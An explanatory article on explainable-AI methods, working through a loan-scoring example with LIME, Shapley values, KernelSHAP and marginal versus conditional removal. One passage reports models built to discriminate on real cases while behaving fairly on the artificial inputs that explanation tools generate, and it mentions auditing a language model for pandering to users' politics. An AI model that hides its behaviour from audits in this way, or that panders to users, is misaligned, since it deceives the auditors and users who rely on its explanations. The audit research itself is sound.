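# Explaining black-box AI decisions with feature attribution, sensitivity analysis and visualisation of model internals

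## Black-box decisions and the three families of technique

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods that show people why an AI system produced a particular output. These methods are needed because many of the systems that score loan applicants, read medical scans or answer questions in text are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output. Researchers use three broad families of technique to find out what drove a decision. Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed. Sensitivity analysis deliberately changes the inputs and measures how the output responds. Visualisation shows what the parts inside a model respond to or represent. Each family answers a different question, and much of the trouble with explanations arises when people mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

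### Scores, thresholds and a worked example

Mathematically, a model is a function that takes a list of features (inputs such as income, a pixel or a word) and returns one or more numbers. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) defines a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, as a mapping from feature values to a score for every possible label. Its opening example is a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. An explanation has to account for outputs such as the 67% chance of survival that this model gives one woman travelling in third class, when only 32% of passengers survived.

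A decision usually comes from comparing such a score with a threshold. The score can change a lot without changing the decision, but near the threshold a tiny change can flip it.

The running example is an invented bank that scores applicants on income, tenure (time in the current job) and savings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = 2 × income + tenure + 4 × income × savings

The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Savings add nothing for an applicant with no income and add more as income rises. Suppose the three features are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each feature then averages 0.5, and the average score is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 2.5.

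One applicant has an income of 0.25, a tenure of 1 and savings of 0.5. The terms add up to 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.0, and the bank refuses the loan. The formula is short enough to read without special techniques, so anyone can check an explanation of the refusal against the arithmetic that produced it, which is rarely possible with a real black box.

### Secret models and complicated ones

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people may be unable to follow a model because it is too complicated for any human to understand, or because it is proprietary and its owner keeps the workings secret. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, uses more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a readable model with three rules, based only on age and number of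 past crimes, predicts this equally well.

Disclosure would help a good deal with a model that is opaque only because it is secret, but much less with a large neural network. Such a network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, whose strengths, called weights, are set by training on data. Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and nobody can trace how they combine. In the largest language models the number is in the billions, and the leading commercial models are also secret.

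Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should train readable models instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy where the data consist of meaningful features, as in lending or criminal justice. She also argues that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This argument is persuasive against a simplified copy meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against an explanation that answers a narrow question. If the bank recomputes a score with a higher income and tells the applicant the result, that statement is exactly right about that one change, however complicated the model is. And in language, no readable model comes close to the performance of large neural networks, so anyone who needs that performance must either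 explain a black box or leave it unexplained.

### One decision or many

A question about a model can be local, concerning a single decision, or global, concerning its behaviour over many cases. Local questions can be easier. *Scope of Interpretability*, from the same textbook, gives the example of apartment prices. Across a whole market, price may not rise in proportion to size, but for one apartment of 100 square metres, adding or removing 10 square metres may change the price almost linearly. A simple local explanation can therefore be more accurate than a global one, as long as it is applied only to that apartment.

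The bank's formula has the same property. Raising income by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score of someone with no savings and 0.6 to the score of someone with savings of 1. The average increase over all applicants is 0.4, which is correct as a global answer but wrong for both of these people.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper describes a worrying case in which a judge receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

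An explanation can seem sensible to people, and even improve their decisions, without being faithful to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that explains each output with a heat map, highlighting the words in a text that supposedly mattered. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, so their decisions improve. Yet every map is false, because the highlighted words had nothing to do with the output.

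They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. It is more practical to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

### The model and the world it predicts

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, and the world may work differently. A longer job tenure raises the score in the bank's formula, but this does not show that staying in a job makes anyone more likely to repay. Using a model as evidence about the world requires a separate argument that its structure matches the world's. According to *Methods Overview*, this argument is hard to make because several models often predict about equally well but imply incompatible conclusions about which features matter. Statisticians call this the Rashomon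 effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing.

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a pattern in a model's outputs as a description of how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a fitted copy can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that never takes race as an input. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS is such a model, and proposes calling fitted copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Her objection is about how COMPAS computes its scores and does not settle whether they are fair, because a model without race among its inputs can still give one racial group higher scores on average.

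### What the investigator has access to

The choice of technique depends first on what the owner of the model will hand over. For explaining decisions, three levels matter.

| Access | What the investigator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The output for any input the investigator chooses | Attribution by removing or changing features; sensitivity analysis |
| Gradients | Also the slope of the output with respect to each feature | Attribution methods that work from slopes |
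| Full internals | Also the weights, and the activations (the numbers that units produce for a given input), with the freedom to alter them | Visualising units; reading and editing what the network represents |

A gradient is the list of those slopes, each giving how fast the output changes as one feature increases slightly. An investigator who can only query the model can estimate the gradient by changing the features slightly, one at a time. This takes a few queries for the bank's three features but around 150,000 for a small colour photograph. A neural network's own software computes every slope in one backward pass.

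Auditors define the levels of access a little differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for access through queries, "grey-box" for access to partial information such as some activations or output probabilities, and "white-box" for access to everything, including gradients. It also describes an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like through a remote interface but cannot copy the weights, so an owner could supply gradients while keeping the model itself secret.

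Researchers disagree about how much an investigator can learn from queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least query access, because it works on every kind of model and shows how the system really behaves. Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. Queries might or might not turn up examples of pandering. If the auditor examined the activations and found no way to tell from them whether a user is conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics. Both positions seem right to me as far as they go, because queries give solid evidence about the inputs tested and much weaker evidence about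 the rest.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators of the most capable models can often only query them, sometimes with access to the model's written-out reasoning, and have days rather than weeks to work. The companies have some reason to limit access, since output probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design. A refused loan applicant typically has less information than any auditor, with only one application and one answer.

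### Where the three families came from

The best-known feature attribution method comes from game theory. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley asked how much it is worth to a player to take part in a game where players can gain by cooperating. He set out three axioms and proved that only one way of assigning values satisfies them. In 2001, Lipovetsky and Conklin used Shapley values to divide the explanatory power of a regression among its variables (*GeoShapley*, 2023). Štrumbelj and Kononenko then applied the idea to single predictions, treating the feature values as players and the change in the prediction as the amount to divide among them. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee brought six existing attribution methods into one framework, which they named SHAP.

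Sensitivity analysis is older and developed around scientific and engineering models, whose formulas are often public but too complicated to reason through. It measures how much of the uncertainty in an output comes from each uncertain input. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, suggest 1905 as a starting date, when Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for variables with a non-linear relationship. Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments followed in the 1920s and 1930s. By the 1980s computers were fast enough to run a complex model on large random samples of inputs. In 1993 Ilya Sobol' showed how to split the variance of the output among the inputs and their combinations.

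Engineers in this field call a method local when it makes small changes around one reference point, and global when it varies all the inputs together over wide ranges. Local methods take little computation but can miss interactions between inputs altogether. Tarantola and colleagues find that global methods still account for only about a fifth of publications.

Many attribution methods, like sensitivity analysis, work by changing inputs and recording outputs. But attribution divides up the score a case already has, while sensitivity analysis measures how that score would respond to a change. For an applicant with no income, the two income terms in the bank's formula add nothing to the score, yet the score would rise faster with income than with tenure or savings.

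Visualisation began when researchers tried to see what their own small neural networks had learned. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained a network on the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, and drew the weights of its units as patterns of black and white squares. One unit separated the English people from the Italians and another distinguished the generations, though nobody had programmed in either distinction. In the 1990s other researchers tried to extract readable rules from trained networks. With image networks, researchers commonly looked for the pictures that made a given unit respond most strongly, and they now apply related tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to language models. These methods can uncover structure that no list of input scores would contain. But a unit that responds to dogs may have had no effect on the label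 the network gave a particular photograph, and checking this requires a further experiment on the network.

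## Setting the question: which output, compared with what

Anyone explaining a decision must first choose a target output and a reference. The target output is the single number to be explained. The reference is the input, or set of inputs, to compare the case with. Different choices can reverse the sign of an attribution even when the arithmetic is right.

### The target output

The bank's raw score is the simplest target, but many models also turn a raw score into a probability. Suppose the bank does this with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, placed so that a score of 2.5 means a 50% chance of repayment:

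probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2.5 − score))

The refused applicant, with a score of 2.0, has a probability of 38%. One more point would raise that to 62%. For someone who scores 6, an extra point raises the probability only from 97% to 99%. Tenure therefore interacts with the other features when the target is the probability, even though its effect on the raw score never depends on them. The target could also be the decision itself, which is what the applicant cares about most.

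When a model has several labels, an explanation can also compare one class with another. Rudin shows why this can matter with two heat maps of one photograph. One map supposedly shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, but they look essentially the same. She objects that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. Explaining the husky's raw score minus the flute's is more informative, because anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, leaving only what favours the husky.

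Choosing which output to explain is harder for language models because they produce a sequence of words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several candidates, including the raw score of a single token (a word or part of a word), the probability of the whole sequence, and whether the answer was correct.

### The reference

If the applicant's tenure stays at 1 and savings at 0.5, the bank's formula reduces to 1 + 4 × income. The actual income of 0.25 gives the score of 2.0. Income's contribution to that score depends on which income the bank compares 0.25 with.

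| Reference income | Score at that income | Contribution of the applicant's income | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | How much did this income help, compared with having none? |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0 | How much did it matter, compared with people who earn the same? |
| 0.375 | 2.5 | −0.5 | How much did it cost, compared with the lowest income that would have secured the loan? |
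| 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 | How much did it cost, compared with an average income? |

The bank could truthfully write that the applicant's income added 1.0 to the score or that it subtracted 1.0, depending on which income it is compared with. The second statement is probably more useful to someone who wants to know why the bank turned them down, since few people compare themselves with an applicant who earns nothing. If the target is the decision rather than the score, income made no difference compared with an income of 0, because the bank would have refused the loan either way.

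*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that in neural networks, too, a feature relevant under one reference can become irrelevant under another. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices as all zeros, the average input, a sample of the training data, or something suited to the data, such as a blurred copy of an image. They consider zeros almost always wrong for images. Zero usually means black, and a pixel equal to its reference gets no credit, so dark parts of a picture would seem not to matter.

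The score of an average input can also differ from the average score over many inputs. In the bank's case both are 2.5, because the features are independent. If people with high incomes also tended to have more savings, the average score would be higher than the score of the average applicant. Anyone explaining the score would then also have to decide whether replacement values must fit the applicant's other features (conditional removal) or not (marginal removal).

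*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, cites the criticism that geoscientists often overlook the choice of reference. It also repeats the advice to choose a reference deliberately, to suit the purpose of the explanation.

### Which technique answers which question

| Question | Technique | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this case get this score? | Feature attribution | Compared with an average income, this income took 1.0 off the score |
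| What would change the result? | Sensitivity analysis of one case, including counterfactuals (changed versions of the case that get a different decision) | An income of 0.375 would have been enough |
| What does the model rely on in general? | Feature importance and sensitivity analysis over many cases | Scores vary far more with income than with tenure |
| What did the model compute on the way? | Visualisation of the model's internals | The formula multiplied income by savings |

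Sarpong and Commey say that published applied papers have treated a feature's attribution as the amount the output would change if the feature rose by one unit. With a baseline of zero, the applicant's income has an attribution of 1.0, but one more unit of income would raise the output by 4 points.

### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same prediction and get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named and measured this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees called it disagreement when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy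 count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. They rarely counted differences in the numbers themselves, since 24 of them thought numbers from different methods were not comparable.

The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Four compare the top features of two explanations. The first is the share of features that appear in both lists, and the other three are the shares that also have the same position, the same sign, or both. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations rank a chosen set of features. One is a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

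They then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets: records of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,000 German loan applications, news articles and photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP change inputs and record the outputs. The other four, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, use slopes.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, which has 20 features instead of 7. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

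Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients multiply slopes by each feature's distance from a reference to get its contribution. On the COMPAS data, the two methods in each pair consistently agreed with each other and consistently disagreed with those in the other pair.

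For the refused applicant, the slopes are 4 for income, 1 for tenure and 1 for savings. Multiplying them by the applicant's values gives 1, 1 and 0.5. Income is four times as important as tenure when measured by slope, but equally important when measured by slope times value, and both calculations are correct. Krishna and colleagues found the same disagreement in logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through the logistic curve and is simple enough to leave little room for error in an attribution method.

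Sarpong and Commey go a little too far when they conclude that, if methods use different references or ways of removing features, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model. If the same methods disagree less on a different model, then the model must have some influence on how much they disagree.

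Their practical advice is sound, though. Before reporting a real disagreement between two methods, an analyst should check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, with the same reference and way of removing features, and that too few samples didn't distort either result. Krishna and colleagues ran their methods until more samples made little difference, or well past the recommended number, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

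In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and chose which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of its disagreements and Gradient × Input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper came out. Another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility and little evidence of faithfulness. The question also left out the explanation's purpose, without which there may be no right answer. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, 12 used personal rules of thumb or had no way of resolving them.

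### What an explanation should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It has no official standing, but these five items would let a reader work out which question an attribution answers and whether it can be reproduced:

- the model and the exact target output, such as a raw score or a probability
- what counts as a feature, and any processing before display (taking absolute values, for example, hides whether a feature helped or hurt)
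- the reference
- how the method fills in missing features
- the number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty

The other items cover the method's mathematical properties, its sampling design or path, tests of the explanation and known weaknesses. One of the paper's examples is a credit model with 14 features, where the target is the probability of default and the reference is 1,000 training records. The listed weaknesses include a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, which makes the attributions understate their joint effect.

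The refused applicant's income lowered the raw score by 1.0 compared with an income of 0.5, with tenure and savings unchanged.

### Whether to use a readable model instead

A bank that could use a readable model would not need to explain a black box. Rudin bases part of her case for readable models on her work predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But being able to interpret the results helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

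Rudin also argues that complicated models make human error more likely. COMPAS uses so many factors that mistyping 1% of them would put a mistake in over half of all questionnaires. It also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing.

The usual reply is that complex models are more accurate. Krishna and colleagues say this is often true, but their own results on tabular data give it little support. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression and the neural network were both 84% accurate. On the German loan data, logistic regression was 74% accurate, compared with 75% for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 70% for the neural network. The German test set had only 200 applicants, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The reply is much stronger for images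 and text, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. A bank should therefore try a readable model first and accept a black box only if it predicts clearly better.

Even with a readable model, people still have to choose which output to explain and what to compare it with. Anyone can read the bank's formula, but income contributes +1.0 or −1.0 depending on the reference. A readable model does remove doubt about whether the explanation matches the computation.

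Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried to build some of that certainty into a language model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. Just before the output layer, the network has to rewrite its activations as a sum of concepts. Of these, 33,732 have labels that people can read, and the network learns about three times as many without labels. A residual holds whatever is left over. Since the output layer only computes weighted sums, the raw score of any candidate token splits exactly into three parts:

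raw score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

The training also supplies a reference. The network learns by filling in hidden words, so it is trained on many inputs with words missing. Most language models instead learn by predicting the next word, so they never learn to treat a blank as missing information.

Before instruction tuning, the labelled and unlabelled concepts together accounted for 88% of the size of the raw scores, and the residual accounted for the rest. Language models wrote the concept labels, and people generally found them sensible. In a blind test on 34 concepts, raters scored how well each label fitted words typical of the concept. They gave the models' labels 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50.

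The concept layer adds only about 4% to the model's size. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. But Steerling-8B answers only 46% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65% for Meta's LLaMA3 8B. Across seven benchmarks, it scores about a tenth below the average of six open models of similar size. After instruction tuning, it scores about a quarter below comparable models.

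The models in the first comparison used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different data, so we can't tell from the benchmarks how much of the gap is due to interpretability. A smaller trial gives more direct evidence that interpretability reduces performance. Removing the residual forces every prediction to pass through the concepts, but performance dropped enough in the trial that the team kept it.

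Only the last step of Steerling-8B is readable in this way. Billions of weights still determine which concepts become active, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. If the breakdown shows that a concept such as bankruptcy drove a particular word, someone still has to find out why that concept was active. The team itself uses Integrated Gradients to trace outputs back to the words of a prompt, one of the methods that Krishna and colleagues tested on ordinary black boxes.

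## Attribution by removing features: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

The most direct way to find out what a feature contributed to an output is to remove it and see how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods are variations on this idea. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature usually means replacing its value with something else. The methods differ mainly in which replacement they use and how many combinations of features they remove.

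### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time. The feature's attribution is the original output minus the output without it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position, to test whether the network recognised the object or relied on its surroundings. If the score for "dog" falls when the square covers the dog but not when it covers the grass, the network is relying on the dog.

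For the refused loan applicant, with zero as the reference, removing income lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.0. Removing tenure also lowers it to 1.0, and removing savings lowers it to 1.5. The attributions are therefore 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, which add up to 2.5. But an applicant with zeros everywhere scores 0, so there are only 2.0 points to explain. The extra 0.5 comes from the interaction between income and savings, which occlusion counts twice because removing either feature sets that term to zero.

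Occlusion makes the opposite mistake when any one of several features is enough to produce the decision. Suppose a spam filter flags any message that contains "lottery" or "prize", and one message contains both. Removing either word alone doesn't change the decision, so both get an attribution of zero, even though they are the only reason for the flag. To avoid both mistakes, a method has to remove features in combination.

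### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates the model near one case with a simple linear formula. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies with random parts removed, and query the model on each.
3. Give each copy a weight of e^(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.
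4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted outputs, usually keeping only a few parts. The coefficients are the attributions.

In one of the paper's examples, a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was 94% accurate on test data. LIME exposed a problem that the accuracy figure alone would have hidden. Its explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

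LIME only requires querying the model, but each explanation takes many queries. Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

LIME's answer also depends on the kernel width, and there is no generally correct width. The loan application has only eight versions with features present or set to zero, so LIME can use all of them instead of a random sample. If D² is the number of features removed, the width changes the attributions as follows:

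| Kernel width σ | Income | Tenure | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide, so all eight versions count equally | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| Very narrow, so versions close to the original dominate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A very narrow kernel reproduces occlusion, including the double counting. Tenure is the same throughout because it doesn't interact with anything.

Random sampling is another source of variation. Suppose LIME drew only four samples. With the full application and the three versions missing one feature, it would give income 1.0 and savings 0.5, but with the empty application and the three versions containing one feature, it would give income 0.5 and savings 0. Four samples are too few to rely on, but even 5,000 are a tiny fraction of the possible versions of a 100-word text. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise because distant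 samples get little weight. Running LIME again with another random seed is an easy way to check.

Formulas of this kind cannot describe some model behaviour. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, which no list of important patches can express. A model may also be too non-linear near the case being explained for a linear formula to fit. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula matches the model on the sampled copies and showing users the result.

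### Shapley values

Shapley values do not require a choice of kernel width. The method starts from the reference and adds the features one at a time, in random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it is added, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

In the loan example with zero as the reference, tenure adds 1.0 whenever it enters. If income enters before savings, income adds 0.5 and savings then add another 0.5 through the interaction. If savings enter first, they add nothing, and income then adds 1.0. Income enters before savings in half the orders, so the Shapley values are 0.75 for income, 1.0 for tenure and 0.25 for savings, which add up to 2.0. In the spam example, whichever word enters first gets all the credit, so each word gets half on average.

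As a formula, the Shapley value φᵢ of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only those features are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the M features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

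Modern accounts usually split Shapley's three axioms into four requirements, which only this formula meets:

- **Efficiency**, which is completeness under another name: the values add up to the output for the case minus the output for the reference.
- **Symmetry**: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Dummy**: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
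- **Additivity**: if two models' outputs are added together, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the two models.

The loan example shows why only one attribution meets these requirements. The score of 2.0 consists of 0.5 that needs only income, 1.0 that needs only tenure, and 0.5 that needs both income and savings. Additivity lets us divide each piece separately. Within a piece, the dummy requirement gives nothing to features that play no part, and symmetry and efficiency divide it equally among the rest. Sarpong and Commey sketch the general proof, which works because every possible v is a weighted sum of pieces like these.

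With the applicant population as the reference, v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. With no features known, this is 2.5. Learning that the applicant's income is 0.25 lowers it by 1.0, whatever else is known. Learning the tenure raises it by 0.5, and learning the savings changes nothing because the applicant's value of 0.5 is exactly average. The Shapley values are therefore −1.0, +0.5 and 0, which add up to −0.5, the applicant's score of 2.0 minus the average score of 2.5.

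In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee gave a further argument for Shapley values, based on consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, its attribution should not fall. They proved that any method that gives each feature a single score other than its Shapley value must violate either consistency or completeness. This includes LIME with its usual kernel. LIME with equal weights gave the Shapley values for the loan only because the interaction involves just two features. If three features had to be present together, equal weights would give each a quarter of the effect, while Shapley values would give each a third.

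### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula uses the model's output for every set of features, and M features have 2^M sets. There are 8 sets for the three features in the loan example, over a million for 20 features and over a billion for 30. If the replacement values come from 100 past applicants, each set takes 100 queries. The simplest shortcut is to average over a random sample of feature orders. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

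KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, estimates all the values at once with a linear fit like LIME's. It replaces LIME's weights with the Shapley kernel. A version of the input with k of its M features present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite for the full input and for the reference, so in practice the fit has to match those two outputs exactly, which ensures completeness. With 15 features, a version with only one feature present gets a weight of 1/15, as does a version with only one missing. A version with seven present gets 1/25,740. Nearly empty versions therefore count as much as nearly full ones, whereas LIME favours the nearly full ones.

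Using every version would give exact Shapley values, but the computation time grows with 2^M + M³, so KernelSHAP uses only a sample. An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), tested the regression on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of its 100. The regression gave much more accurate estimates than sampling orders did. The paper also found that the choice of kernel significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided among the features. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general method for making local approximations. Each case is defined by how it changes the inputs, what kind of simple model it fits and how it measures that model's errors.

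TreeSHAP is faster because it uses the model's internal structure. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced it for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees, a type common in finance. Instead of evaluating each set separately, it goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of all sets that would reach each leaf. Additivity then lets it sum the values across trees. The running time grows with T × L × D², for T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million steps, however many features there are. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces D² to D, or about 384,000 steps in this example.

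TreeSHAP's results are exact, but it needs access to the trees, so an outside auditor who can only query the model would have to use KernelSHAP or sample feature orders. All three methods require deciding what a missing feature means.

### Marginal and conditional removal

When features are correlated, the attributions depend on whether replacement values are chosen to fit the remaining features (conditional removal) or chosen regardless of them (marginal removal). The bank's features are independent, so both methods give the same attributions for the loan.

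Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| What is known | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
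|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

With conditional removal, knowing feature 2 reveals feature 1, so whichever feature enters first gets the full 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives the unused feature half the credit.

Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. They argue that an explanation should describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs, and changing feature 2 does nothing. This doesn't require knowing how income and savings affect each other in the real world, only how the numbers fed into the program affect its output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional removal but used marginal removal as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal removal is the right method and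 that the original definition was wrong. They warn against trying to improve SHAP by making it truly conditional.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a model of diabetes progression. The model used 3 of its 10 features, but conditional removal also gave credit to the other 7. In a fairness audit, this could make a model appear to use a feature that it ignores. They also object to the claim that Shapley values are the unique fair answer, because the uniqueness proof starts from a given v, and researchers define v in several ways that give very different results. Their proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces missing features with the values of a single reference input, as in the loan calculation with zeros.

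Conditional removal is also hard to estimate. If no past applicant shares any of a new applicant's exact values, the raw data contain nobody to compare them with. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. Analysts therefore have to smooth the data or build a second model of how the features relate, and errors in that model affect the explanation.

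Marginal removal has its own serious weakness: it creates off-distribution inputs. In the example above, it runs the model on cases where feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0, which never occur. A different model, with the formula 11 × feature 1 − 10 × feature 2, gives the same output as the original on every real case. But its marginal Shapley values are 5.5 and −5, compared with 0.5 and 0 for the original. The new model's values correctly describe its formula, but the large opposing effects never appear in any real decision.

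In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22. They point out that a model has learned little about inputs unlike its training data, so its outputs on them may have no bearing on a real case. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations looked fair.

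Conditional removal avoids these inputs, but its results depend on which features the analyst includes. If the analyst adds a third feature that also always equals feature 1, each feature's share falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, even though the model's outputs haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues note that two audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different scores for a sensitive feature. One proposed remedy is to credit whichever feature causes the others, but analysts then need to know which feature that is.

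Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. For a refused loan they recommend marginal removal. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced as many as 10 of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much more when the rankings came from marginal removal. However, this test strongly favours marginal removal, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the raw score changes when that feature is set to its average.

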